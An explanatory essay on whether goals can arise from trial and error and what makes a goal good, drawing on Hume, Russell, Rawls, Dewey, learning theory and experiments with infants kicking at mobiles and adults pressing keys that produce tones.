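# Can goals come from trial and error, and what makes a goal good?

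## What is a goal, and what would it mean to create one?

A goal is an outcome or activity that an agent represents and acts to bring about or maintain. Philosophers also use the older word "end". Catching a train is a goal, and so is staying fit or raising a child. People explain most of what they do by naming goals, as in "She is running because she wants to catch the 8:15." But much behaviour begins with no goal in view. Babies wave their arms, bored people doodle, and someone waiting in a friend's kitchen fiddles with whatever is on the table. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, researchers who build learning machines have asked what part such behaviour plays in giving agents their goals. Trial and error may only help an agent find better ways to get what it already wants, or it may sometimes lead the agent to want something new.

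What makes one goal better than another is a separate question, which belongs to ethics. People come to want admirable, pointless and vile things, and it isn't obvious what standard to judge them by. The standard might depend on the person's other wants, on what it is like to pursue the goal, or on something independent of what anyone wants.

### Ends and means

Most goals serve other goals. People pursue an instrumental end because it helps them reach a further goal, and a final end for its own sake. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man replies that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but he can't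 give a reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that such a chain can't go on for ever, and that something must be "desirable on its own account".

Hume's argument shows only that at any given moment a person wants some things for no further reason, and only if the person's reasons neither continue without end nor go in a circle (a possibility Hume doesn't raise here). It doesn't show how many such things there are, or whether they stay the same from year to year. Hume's two chains of reasons both end in pleasure or pain, but another person's might end in the welfare of a child or the proof of a theorem. A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. For example, a runner can want to be healthy for its own sake and also to keep her job.

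Some goals are parts of a further goal rather than causes of it, a relation philosophers call constitutive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), a latte may cause pleasure, and that pleasure may be part of being happy.

Calling something a final end describes how a person pursues it and doesn't praise it. Christine Korsgaard (2011), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Good, theories of the*, separates two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first, between ends and means, is about whether people value a thing for its own sake or for what it brings. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, is about whether a thing's value comes from itself or from its relation to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether an end must have intrinsic value, so we can know that someone pursues a thing for its own sake without knowing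 whether it is worth anything.

### Habits, needs, wishes and functions

Several other things explain behaviour and are easily mistaken for goals. A habit is a settled way of acting that a familiar situation triggers. A commuter who turns left out of her front door on a Sunday, when the shop she wants is to the right, isn't pursuing anything by turning left. She formed the habit while pursuing a goal, and it persists even when she no longer has that goal. Psychologists use this distinction in their experiments, counting behaviour as goal-directed only if it depends on what the agent expects an act to bring about and on how much the agent now values that result.

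A need is whatever a creature must have in order to live or do well, whether or not it has any idea of the thing. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, so getting it was not their goal. A wish involves an idea of what is wanted but no action to bring it about. Someone can wish for sunshine on Saturday, or wish to have been born taller, but can't do anything about either. A biological function, on one common account, is the effect of a part or behaviour that explains why natural selection kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart doesn't represent anything. People do talk as if living things without minds had aims. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, notes that when we call a plant's roots good we seem to take up the plant's point of view, and he concedes that doing so is somewhat artificial.

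Impulse is harder to place. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), the philosopher Bertrand Russell contrasts acts that spring from direct impulse with acts that a person controls by conscious purpose, such as getting out of bed despite a passionate desire to stay there. He thinks the higher animals can also control their impulses a little. For example, a dog will let its master hurt it to get a thorn out of its paw. He also warns against exaggerating how much of civilised life conscious purpose guides. Undirected activity, which no represented outcome guides, is furthest from purpose. Examples include fidgeting and running a thumb over guitar strings while thinking about something else.

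### Reason and the choice of ends

On a familiar view, people can reason about how to get what they want but not about what to want. Hume gives the classic argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He recognises two kinds of reasoning. One deals with abstract relations, as arithmetic does, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to use the total when he pays his debts or goes to market. The other deals with causes and effects, and nobody cares that one thing causes another if he is indifferent to both. So reasoning alone never starts an action. Hume argues that it can't stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reasoning can't supply one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also argues that a passion such as anger can't be false because,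 unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything.

Even so, Hume thinks reasoning can change many wants. A man who longs for a fruit because he believes it is delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. A person who wills an act only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it doesn't work. Hume counts a passion as unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't work, and even then he puts the fault in the judgment. A want that involves neither mistake is not contrary to reason, he says, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

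Hume would still condemn a man with such a preference, and would do so from sentiment. Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), argues that Hume was not a moral sceptic and gave reason a major role in settling moral principles. For Hume, reasoning shows people which qualities and actions are useful and which are harmful, and a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes them side with the useful ones.

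Two centuries later, Russell put the view more bluntly. He defined reason as "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and said it has nothing to do with the choice of ends. A traveller who wants to reach New York reasons badly if he boards the plane for Constantinople, but reason does not determine whether he should want to go to New York. The only aim Russell counts as irrational is one that is impossible to achieve.

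One of Russell's own examples shows a problem with his account of reason. An old-fashioned schoolmaster takes great pleasure in caning boys but also wants to think himself benevolent, so he persuades himself that caning reforms them. Russell can criticize this man for deceiving himself. But if the schoolmaster stopped wanting to seem kind and caned openly for pleasure, Russell's account of reason would give him no grounds for criticism, though he would still have strong feelings about the caning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* records that Russell could not believe that his own dislike was all that was wrong with wanton cruelty, but could not see how to refute the arguments that it was.

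Philosophers still dispute whether reasoning stops at final ends. In *Choosing Ends* (2008), David Schmidtz grants that we cannot justify a final end the way we justify the steps leading to it, by showing what they are good for. This claim is narrower than Russell's, since there may be some other way to justify a final end.

Even if Hume and Russell are right about the limits of reasoning, a person's final ends need not be fixed. If reasoning doesn't supply them, something else does. Hume mentions instincts "originally implanted in our natures", such as the love of life and kindness to children. But many people also come to want things they weren't born wanting, such as to play the guitar.

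### The borrowed guitar

A woman who can't play the guitar picks one up while waiting in a friend's flat. She strums idly, her other hand resting anywhere on the neck, and one of the sounds pleases her. She tries to repeat it, misses, shifts a finger and finds it. She asks to borrow the guitar for the weekend. A year later she practises most evenings and wants to play well, but she can't say what for, just as Hume's man couldn't say why he hated pain.

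It would be natural to say that she has created a goal, but the phrase could mean three different things.

It could mean that she found a new means to an old goal. She had always liked pleasant sounds and disliked being bored, and the guitar turned out to be a good way to get one and avoid the other. In that case, she learned something about causes and effects by trial and error, but her final ends didn't change. If that is all that happened, her interest in the guitar should behave as Hume says the willing of means does. If she could get pleasant sounds and full evenings more easily some other way, she should be willing to put the guitar down without regret.

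It could mean that she formed a definite goal out of a vague need. Perhaps she had been restless for months and could not have said what was missing. That restlessness was not yet a goal, because she had no outcome in mind that would end it. Playing the guitar made the need definite. Playing is now part of what a satisfying life consists in for her, which is the constitutive relation again. It is not quite a means, because the need never specified a result that playing could bring about. Richardson, in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, describes a deliberate version of this process, in which a person makes a guiding end more specific by looking for the version that best fits all her other ends. The guitarist, however, started playing before she deliberated about anything. The American philosopher John Dewey held that aims generally form this way, within activity already under way.

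Or it could mean that she came to have a new final end, in that she now wants to play well for its own sake and a year ago she didn't. Rawls describes a mechanism that could bring this about, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have trained, and they enjoy it more as the ability grows or its use becomes more complex, so someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. He pictures activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some new ones. He thinks people tend to climb whatever chain they are on until the strain of learning more cancels the gain. As they climb, their wants change. The sound that delighted the guitarist on her first afternoon no longer holds her attention, and she wants to play pieces she couldn't have told apart back then.

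Rawls offers this as a tendency with many exceptions, and he supports it mainly with everyday observation and the behaviour of children and some animals. Even if it is true, a sceptic can argue that the woman may always have had one standing end, to enjoy using her abilities, and that the guitar is merely her latest means to it. The Aristotelian Principle fits that view well, because it favours no activity over another. But the enjoyment may explain how she came to want to play without being what she wants. One way to tell is to ask whether she would trade the guitar for chess if she were promised equal absorption and no tedious beginner's months. If she would, playing was a means. If she would feel that she had lost something chess did not replace, playing well has become an end of its own. People's answers to such offers are not very reliable, and a woman in her first year might answer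 differently from month to month.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the guitarist has a new final end, an account of how she acquired it can't by itself settle whether she ought to pursue it. In a later part of the *Treatise*, Hume complains that every writer on morals he has read moves without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He says that the "ought" expresses something new and that the writer should give the reader a reason for it. Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that scholars disagree about how to read the passage, but a modest version of the point is enough here. From "she came to want this after enjoying a sound" it does not follow that she ought to practise. That conclusion depends on a further premise, perhaps that people ought to pursue whatever they have come to enjoy, and that premise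 needs its own defence.

It would be hard to defend the claim that a goal is good because of how it arose. Consider a boy who accidentally bumps into another child, hears him yelp and finds it funny. He tries again, misjudges the push, and adjusts it until he gets the yelp. Years later he is a man who wants to make others suffer for its own sake. His goal developed as the guitarist's did, from an accident he liked and repeated into a settled want. If that kind of history were enough to make her goal good, it would make his good too. Rawls suggests that natural selection may have favoured creatures who enjoy using their abilities, but he says that this explanation does not justify that side of human nature. How a goal arose may still be evidence for or against it, as news of a bribe is evidence against a verdict, but only for someone who already has some idea of what a good goal or a good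 verdict would be.

The man who wants others to suffer is psychologically possible. Hume observes that when someone injures him, he often wants the offender to suffer, quite apart from any advantage to himself. Hume's desire is a response to an injury, but this man wants others to suffer even when they haven't injured him. He may also be very good at what he does, but that doesn't make him a good person. Rawls remarks that one can call a man a good assassin, meaning that he has the skills a conspirator would look for, without approving of those skills, and that whether he is a good person is "a separate question altogether".

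Rawls also invented a character whose goal, by contrast, hurts nobody. This man's only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic dread of company that the counting helps him avoid. But if the man's nature really is to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that a life planned around counting grass is rational for him, and that the counting is therefore good for him. Many people will still want to say that the guitarist has the better goal. But she too began with a small pleasure that she wanted to repeat, so they will have to explain the difference by something other than how the goals began.

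## How could an aimless act turn into a goal?

John Dewey thought that aims in general begin as the guitarist's did. People act, get a result they hadn't planned, like it, and can then act to bring it about again. The difficulty is that if the guitarist was already disposed to like some sounds more than others, she may have had a sort of goal before she touched the strings.

### Dewey's hungry infant

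Dewey thinks anyone who watches children can see that people act even when they want nothing. A waking child is always doing something, and an adult with nothing to do will at least daydream. Dewey therefore rejects a common picture of action, in which a person rests until a want disturbs her, acts to satisfy it, and then rests again. If that picture were right, every act would need a goal to set it off, and it would be hard to see how a first goal could come out of acting. Dewey thinks it is absurd to ask what makes people act at all, and that we can sensibly ask only why someone does one thing rather than another.

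According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey divided conduct into impulse, habit and reflective action, based on how far an idea of what one is doing guides it. Impulses include reflexes, appetites and aimless movements such as stretching and fidgeting. A newborn gets milk by sucking at the breast, but it doesn't suck in order to get milk, because it has no idea yet that milk will come. A desire is for something definite, whereas an impulse needs some outlet, and the child's surroundings largely determine which one it finds. In Dewey's example, fear can grow into cowardice or sensible caution, depending on what the people around the child encourage and forbid.

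A crying infant shows how an end could develop from an impulse. The example comes from Dewey's *Theory of valuation* (1939), and it is easiest to follow in steps:

1. A hungry newborn cries, with no end in view.
2. Someone hears the crying and feeds it.
3. The feeding relieves its hunger.
4. The infant notices that crying brought a feeding, and connects the two.
5. The next time it is hungry, it cries because it expects crying to bring relief.

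The infant has an end-in-view only at the last step. This is Dewey's term for a foreseen result that an agent adopts to guide its present actions. The crying may sound the same as before, but the infant now has a different reason for it.

An aimless act can turn into a goal in large part through how other people respond to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if parents respond to every cry alike, the child's desires multiply without regard for anyone else. Parents who respond selectively shape what the child tries to get and how it tries to get it. Dewey thinks children learn about their own motives in much the same way. A child grabs food without a thought for anyone, the adults call it greedy, and after that the child can see grabbing as greedy and hold back. For Dewey, greed is a feature of the act that the adults disliked and the child learned to look out for, not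 a force behind the first grab.

Dewey tells similar stories about adults and whole societies. People threw things before they had anything to aim at. They saw where the things landed, liked some of the results and began to aim. Later they made targets because targets made throwing more interesting. Language, in his account, grew out of babbling and gesture without anyone setting out to invent it. People could want to read and write well only after they had language.

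These histories are guesses, and Dewey offers little evidence for them. But the language example shows that some goals can't come before the activity, because the activity produces what people later want.

### Habit and interruption

An act that works tends to become a habit. Dewey thought that habits take over most of what people do and go almost unnoticed while they run smoothly. Reflection begins when a habit fails. Dewey describes a traveller who walks along confidently, without thinking about the road or where it leads, until something stops him. He is confused for a moment, then starts to look around, and his interrupted walking gives him a sense of where he had been going. He remembers what he set out to do, sees what is in the way and makes a plan. He may have had a destination all along, but the interruption makes him think about it and lets him change it.

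In Dewey's account, deliberation is trial and error in the imagination. A person pictures one course of action, follows it until it runs into trouble, and tries another. She can take back mistakes she has only imagined. The search stops when she finds a course that lets her act again without leaving another strong tendency blocked.

An obstacle may change the guitarist's aim. Suppose she has got into the habit of strumming loudly every evening, and a neighbour complains. She could play more quietly, play at a friend's house, or give it up and go running. Each option would keep a different part of what she had, so for the first time she has to ask what she liked about it. If she finds that playing quietly appeals to her and running doesn't, she may come away with a new aim, to learn a quiet style properly.

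Dewey adds that a pleasant idea isn't an aim until the person has some notion of how to bring it about. People dreamed of flying for a long time, but they could aim at it only after they had studied how a bird, which is heavier than air, stays up. Similarly, the infant had to get relief at least once without planning to before it could plan to get relief.

### The objection that success comes first

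The weak point in this account is the step where people like what they have stumbled on. Feeding was a relief to Dewey's infant because the infant was already hungry. Had it been full, the same feeding would have been a nuisance, and it would have learned something quite different about crying. A critic can turn this into a general argument:

1. To learn by trial and error, an agent must keep some trials and drop others.
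2. It can do that only if something separates success from failure.
3. Whatever separates success from failure is a goal, or does the work of a goal.
4. So a goal, or something that does the work of one, was there before the learning began.
5. So trial and error finds means to goals that are already there, and never creates a goal.

The argument depends on the word "error". A stone that rolls down a hill makes no mistake, wherever it stops. When the guitarist puts her finger on the wrong fret, it is wrong only because she is trying to find a particular sound again. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) make the related claim that the goal-directed activity of living things can always go well or badly, and so comes with a standard of correctness. A bird building a nest, for example, has to work towards some internal standard, and a nest that falls short of it is a mistake.

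Yet the same article gives reason to doubt that the standard must be a goal. Hill and colleagues use "goal-directed" more widely than psychologists usually do, and they separate being goal-directed from having a goal. Their main example is blood clotting, which can go wrong when a clot forms too late to stop a wound bleeding, or forms where there is no wound and blocks an artery. But platelets have no idea of a wound. They react to collagen rather than to the injury. Collagen is a protein that platelets reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged, and they respond to a short sequence of amino acids repeated along it. Hill and colleagues call such a stand-in a marker.

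So the third premise covers two very different cases: real goals, and the many things that sort better results from worse, as a goal does, without the agent representing any result. If the infant's hunger is of the second kind, the argument reaches only its fourth line. The critic can reach the fifth only if there is a real goal at the start and whatever comes later is a means to it.

### Selectors that are not goals

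Dewey could say that hunger isn't a goal. He held that "hunger" names an activity, which in an infant is the blind hunt for the breast, and not a motive behind that activity. He also distinguished valuing from desiring. In his sense, an infant values something just by turning towards it or taking it in, and may have no idea what it is valuing. Hunger and its relief would then sort the infant's trials much as a sieve sorts gravel. We can call anything that causes some trials to be kept and others dropped a "selector". A goal can be a selector, but so can pain or the shape of a hole in a sieve.

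Psychologists had worked out such a mechanism before Dewey wrote about his infant. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and scrambled until some movement happened to open the door, and over many trials they got out sooner. Thorndike's law of effect, which he drew from such results, states that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a response and the situation in which the animal made it, while discomfort weakens it. The cat doesn't need to foresee anything, because satisfaction strengthens the connection after the act.

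Thorndike called a state satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often does things to reach and keep it. But an animal that does things to reach a state looks very much like it has a goal, so a critic can say that Thorndike has hidden the goal in his definition. The best answer is that an animal can hold on to food in front of it without having any idea of food when there is none. That may be true of some animals and not of others, and we can't tell which from Thorndike's law.

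Donald Campbell, another American psychologist, generalised the mechanism in 1960. He argued that trial and error needs only a way of producing variations, a consistent process for selecting among them and a way of keeping the ones selected. The variations can be blind, meaning that nothing guides them towards what will work. Campbell also explained where selectors come from. An animal that spits out bitter food doesn't have to be poisoned to learn what is poisonous, because the taste stands in for the poison. Its dislike of bitterness came from an earlier round of selection, in which animals that swallowed bitter plants left fewer offspring. Tracing selectors back far enough leads to creatures that survived and creatures that didn't, none of which had survival as an aim at that stage. Survival explains only which creatures are still around. None of them need have represented it or acted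 for its sake, which is a reason not to call it the goal of the whole process.

This defeats the claim that a real goal must come first, but it doesn't show how a goal could come later. One version of it even seems to leave no room for goals. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in a 1981 paper that natural selection, individual learning and the evolution of cultures all work through selection by consequences, and concluded that purposes explain nothing. He thought that instead of saying someone acts for the sake of a result, we should say that similar acts have had that result in the past. If so, Dewey's infant never comes to cry in order to be fed, and only cries more often because crying has worked before.

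### A tendency without a goal

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what such a mechanism achieves and what it leaves out. Suppose that whenever the infant lies awake in its cot, there is a probability p of 0.2 that it cries. Suppose that crying always brings food, and that each feeding moves p halfway from where it is to 1. The rule is:

new p = p + (1 − p)/2

The first feeding raises p from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the second raises it to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. After n feedings, p is 1 − 0.8 × (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. At the start the infant cries, on average, one out of every five times it lies awake, and after two feedings it cries four times out of five. An observer would say it had learned that crying brings food.

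But the rule stores only one number, the strength of the tendency to cry, and nothing about food. Each feeding raised that number and changed nothing else. Suppose someone feeds the infant until it is full and puts it back in its cot. The number is still 0.8, so the infant will probably cry. Or suppose crying stops working and kicking starts to bring food instead. The infant goes on crying as before, because the rule has no way to lower the number. If we added a second rule that lowered it after each failure, the crying would fade, but only after a run of failures. The infant still wouldn't stop crying just because it no longer wanted food.

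For crying to be a means to a goal, the infant must represent the result, and whether it cries must depend on how strongly it expects that result and how much it wants it now. The simplest version replaces p with two numbers. Let e be how likely the infant thinks crying is to bring food, and let v be how much it wants food at the moment, from 0 to 1. The probability of crying is then e × v. If e is 0.8 and the infant is as hungry as it can be, v is 1 and the probability is 0.8, the same as under the old rule. If the infant is full, v is 0 and it doesn't cry. If it discovers that kicking also brings food, it has a reason to kick as soon as it wants food, without first building up a separate tendency to kick over many feedings.

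A hungry infant may therefore behave the same way whether it has a goal or only a tendency. Psychologists design experiments to tell the two apart by making the food less valuable or by stopping the act from producing it. In Dewey's fourth step, the infant connects crying with feeding, and in the fifth it uses the connection. Trial and error gives the infant this connection to learn, but the infant must already be able to represent a result that isn't there yet. Dewey therefore explains how a creature with this ability comes to have a particular goal, but not how creatures became able to have goals at all.

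### Failure as a loss of coordination

Hunger is obviously hunger for something, so it is easy to suspect a hidden goal in it. Perhaps success and failure can arise from the activity itself, without depending on a need outside it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that an error is a breakdown of coordination among the agent's own ways of moving and sensing. When someone goes to open a fridge, reaching forward depends on a leg taking her weight, and opening her hand depends on the handle being where her arm has brought it. If the handle isn't there, the movements no longer fit together.

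They start their explanation with habits. A habit maintains itself, as a stream does by deepening the bed that channels it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of habits that depend on one another can hold together or start to break down, so each movement can help or harm the web. The idea fits a beginner on the guitar quite well. Her right hand has settled into a rhythm, a finger of her left hand slips, and the next stroke lands on a dead string. She would feel this as a stumble even if she had no tune in mind.

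Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as attractors, states that a system tends to move towards, as a ball rolls into a dip. Their surface is elastic, so the ball changes the slopes as it rolls. They add further conditions because if an agent's goal were simply the state it ends up in, no agent could ever fail, and the goal of every living thing would be to die. The behaviour must start in relation to the goal. It must be able to adjust to disturbances, or switch to another method if something blocks the first. How it ends must also affect what the agent does next. After success the agent turns to something else, and after failure it either tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or gives up and does something that makes sense given what it has given up. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking in order to find it, though she does bend down in order to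 pick it up. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun has no goal in doing so. The infant with only a number for crying has no goal either, since it would cry just as much when full.

It is less clear how far this answers the objection. It does locate failure in the activity itself, without appealing to hunger or to any represented result. But fit among movements still selects some movements over others, and the critic never denied that something must do the selecting. Barandiaran and Rama also arrange goals in levels, each serving the one above. At the highest level they put the self-maintenance of the agent's whole organisation of behaviour, which they call the system's main goal. The critic will say that this goal was there from the start.

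They have an answer, since they also hold that nothing in the agent needs to encode such a norm explicitly. In this report's terms, that makes self-maintenance a selector and not a goal, so their reply is a version of the previous one. But it adds an idea that Thorndike and Campbell lack, which is that an activity shaped by the selector can become part of the selector. Hunger is much the same from one year to the next, but a web of habits changes as a person acts. After a year of practice, the guitarist's evenings, her hands and some of her friendships are organised around playing, and a month without a guitar would upset all of them, though it would have upset nothing a year earlier.

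### Exploring with the goal left open

The critic may also be right that a goal came first, without it being the goal the person ended up with. Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, point out that one act can have goals at several levels. With one movement of a finger, someone flips a switch, turns on a light, brightens the room and makes it easier to read. They think psychologists go wrong when they look at only one level and then describe exploration as action without a goal. In one set of experiments, people moved a dot around a screen, either to hit a square or as they pleased. The experimenters called the second the "no-goal condition", although the people in it were still trying to make the dot move.

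On this account, exploration combines definite goals at the lower levels with an unspecific one higher up. A woman walking home from work by a new route knows at each corner which way she means to turn. She also hopes to come across something interesting, but she couldn't say what. She passes a small gallery, goes in, and the following week walks that way to visit it. Gozli and Dolcini think that a person's settled goals depend on a history of such discoveries. Someone who presses a strange button and sees a light come on has turned on the light, but without control over it, because she didn't know the button was connected to the light. Once she knows, she can set out to turn it on.

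This suits the guitarist better than talk of blind movement does, because when she strummed she meant to touch the strings and hear something. If she was after something interesting all along, playing the guitar becomes part of that goal, though the critic can still say it is only a means to it. The goal is too open to pick out the guitar, a gallery or anything else in advance, so she settles what it consists of for her when she finds the guitar.

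But if her goal didn't specify what would be interesting, something else must have made the guitar interest her when the coffee table didn't. Presumably that was her liking for certain sounds, which is again a selector. The account also fits infants less well than adults. Gozli and Dolcini say that exploration without any goal would hardly count as genuine action. That may be a fair use of the word, but a newborn's arms move whether or not we call it action, and it is hard to believe that the newborn is hoping to discover something. For the earliest goals, a selector that isn't a goal is still the better explanation.

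### Motives that outlive their causes

Another reply concerns what happens to a motive after trial and error has started. In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of, which he called functional autonomy. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he first went to sea to earn a living, and a craftsman who can't bring himself to do careless work even though his income no longer depends on the quality. Allport compares such motives to a tree that grew from a seed but isn't kept alive by it.

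If he is right, the objection fails at its last step even if a real goal did come first. The sailor went to sea for wages, but that doesn't show that he now wants the sea for the sake of wages. We can illustrate the difference with the two-number version of the infant. Suppose the guitarist values playing only because it relieves boredom. Then its value to her is the chance that it will relieve boredom multiplied by how much she wants relief. On an evening when she isn't bored, she wants no relief, so the value is 0. If playing has become a final end, it also has a value, say 0.5, that doesn't depend on what it leads to. The total on the same evening is then 0.5, so she picks up the guitar.

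Allport's examples don't prove that this happens, because an old need may still be driving the behaviour unnoticed. The sailor may miss the company or respect he had on board, and the craftsman may fear what his neighbours would say. To show that a motive has become independent, one would have to take away everything the activity used to bring and see whether the motive lasts. Even that wouldn't be enough, because habits also last, as the commuter's left turn did. Out of habit alone, the sailor would go back to the old quay in the mornings, but if he wanted to be at sea, he would ask about other ships if he was turned away from the first, and stop asking once he was aboard.

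Allport's phrase also doesn't explain how a motive becomes independent of its original cause. One possible explanation is Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, since what holds the guitarist's attention changes as her skill grows. Another is the web of habits in Barandiaran and Rama's theory. Either explanation could be true of some people and not of others.

### What trial and error can create

The critic is right that trial and error can't make a goal where nothing yet favours one result over another. In every example, hunger, a liking for certain sounds, or the fit of one movement with the next favoured some results over others. And an agent that learns only a new way to get what it already wanted hasn't created a goal.

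But an agent can form a definite goal from a need it didn't know how to meet, or didn't even know it had, and the objection doesn't rule this out. Dewey's infant does this. Hunger determined which results would bring relief, but the newborn had no result in mind. After some weeks it has one, and this goal is new, although the hunger was there from the start.

It is harder to say whether trial and error can also lead to a new final end. The objection doesn't rule it out, because a selector can help produce a want that later persists without it. Dewey's infant isn't an example, since it presumably stops wanting to be fed as soon as it is full, but the guitarist may be. To find out, we would need to know whether people or animals keep pursuing a thing after whatever first taught them to pursue it has lost its value, and if so, whether they pursue it as a goal or only out of habit.

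## What do experiments on infants, animals and adults show?

Dewey didn't test his story about the crying infant. In the 1960s, the American psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier came close to testing it by accident. She was trying to study, but her six-week-old son wouldn't stop crying. She usually distracted him with the mobile above his crib. That day she used the belt from her dress to tie the mobile to his foot, so that it moved whenever he moved his leg. He kicked more while the belt was on and stopped when she took it off.

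### The baby and the mobile

Babies make many undirected movements, and these begin long before anyone would say a child has goals. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, date the first spontaneous movements to about seven and a half weeks of gestation. In experiments with the mobile, psychologists can watch some of these movements turn into attempts to do something.

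Rovee-Collier turned her observation into an experiment (Rovee and Rovee, 1969). *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) describes the procedure, which more than a hundred later articles used. For the first three minutes, a ribbon connects the baby's leg to an empty stand, and the experimenter counts kicks to get a baseline. For the next nine minutes, the ribbon is attached to a stand that holds the mobile, so every kick shakes it. Then the ribbon goes back to the empty stand for three minutes. Babies of two to three months doubled or tripled their kicking within the first few minutes with the mobile.

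The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had seen his two-month-old son do something similar with toys hanging above his crib, and thought the boy was moving out of joy. If he was right, babies kick because the moving mobile excites them. But when Rovee-Collier and her colleagues looked at each leg separately, only the tied leg kicked more. When they moved the ribbon to the other leg, the babies kicked more with that leg instead. The evidence is less clear for the youngest babies. In another study, two-month-olds moved all their limbs more, and only four-month-olds moved mainly the arm that worked the mobile. A later team did not find this change with age.

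There are other reasons for caution. Researchers usually count a baby as having learned if it kicks at one and a half times its starting rate for any two minutes in a row. Babies' movements vary a lot, so some will pass by luck. Researchers have often left babies who never pass out of the results. Sen and Gredebäck report that 15 per cent of babies were left out overall, but some experiments left out as many as half. They also report that several research groups did not publish their studies because the learning effect was unreliable.

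Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion-capture cameras to track the feet of 16 babies aged three to four months. Each baby first lay under a still mobile. Then an experimenter turned the mobile regardless of what the baby did. Next the researchers connected one of the baby's feet to the mobile for up to six minutes, then disconnected it and left the mobile still. When the experimenter turned the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34 per cent less than before, which suggests that a moving mobile doesn't simply excite them. The connected foot travelled about 6.4 metres in the first minute and about 10.1 in each baby's most active minute. After the researchers disconnected it, the foot kept moving at 10.3 metres a minute. Sloan and colleagues think the babies were trying to make the mobile move again.

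The rise to 10.1 metres partly results from how it was measured, because every baby has a most active minute. The movement after disconnection is better evidence, but by then the babies had been in the crib for about eight minutes on average and may have been getting restless. A study that Sen and Gredebäck describe makes restlessness a less likely explanation. When the experimenters disconnected the mobile, the babies had a burst of movement in the limb that had moved it, and their brain activity showed a response that researchers associate with a broken expectation.

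The same recordings suggest how a baby might discover that it is moving the mobile. One boy moved for about three seconds, saw the mobile turn, froze for about three and a half seconds until it stopped, then moved again. After a minute of this he lay fairly still for 25 seconds, and at about 95 seconds his rate of movement nearly doubled. He probably learned as much from the pauses as from the kicks, because a baby who never stopped moving couldn't rule out that something else was turning the mobile. Other babies showed different patterns, and one girl was still speeding up gradually six minutes in. Sloan and colleagues analysed only the boy's discovery in detail, and a sudden rise in foot speed doesn't prove that he had understood anything.

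A much simpler learner could produce the rise. Sen and Gredebäck discuss computer simulations in which a program kicks more and more without representing any connection between kicking and the mobile. The program works like the version of Dewey's infant that stores only the strength of its tendency to cry. Real babies probably do more. They respond to a familiar mobile a week later, and some cried when experimenters replaced a mobile of ten toys with one of two. Those babies seem to have expected the larger mobile and minded the difference, but this doesn't show that they kicked in order to see the larger one.

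The learning also changed how some babies moved. *Infant Exploratory Learning* describes an experiment in which babies had to work out, without any demonstration, which leg movements turned on a mobile. Those who succeeded began to move their hip and knee less in step than young babies normally do. They had learned a new movement by trial and error, rather than just repeating an old one more often.

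All of this depends on the babies liking what the mobile did. Rovee-Collier thought they also liked controlling it. Either liking would be a selector that the babies already had before the experiment.

### Keys and tones

In 2001, the psychologists Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel published experiments on whether people learn the effects of their actions even when they have no interest in those effects. They were testing ideomotor theory, an old idea that a movement becomes linked in memory to whatever regularly follows it. The link is supposed to work in both directions, so that thinking of the result calls up the movement.

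*Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?* describes a procedure in which people pressed a left or a right key, as they chose, about 200 times. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low one. In the second phase, the tones came first. In some experiments, people could respond to a tone with either key, and they tended to choose the one that had produced it.

Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated one of these experiments in four German laboratories. The 110 people in the analysis chose the matching key 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The effect size, which compares the average effect with how much people differ, was 0.49, about half the original 0.94. Individual scores ran from 25 to 99 per cent, so some people may have deliberately followed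 a rule such as "low tone, left key". When the researchers left out the most extreme scores, the average fell to 54.7 per cent, still above chance.

Another of their experiments gives a clearer sign that people anticipate results. Pressing a key lit up a box on the screen, on the same side as the key or on the opposite side. People took about 15 milliseconds longer to press when the box was on the opposite side. The box lit up only after the press, so something about the coming result must have affected the press beforehand.

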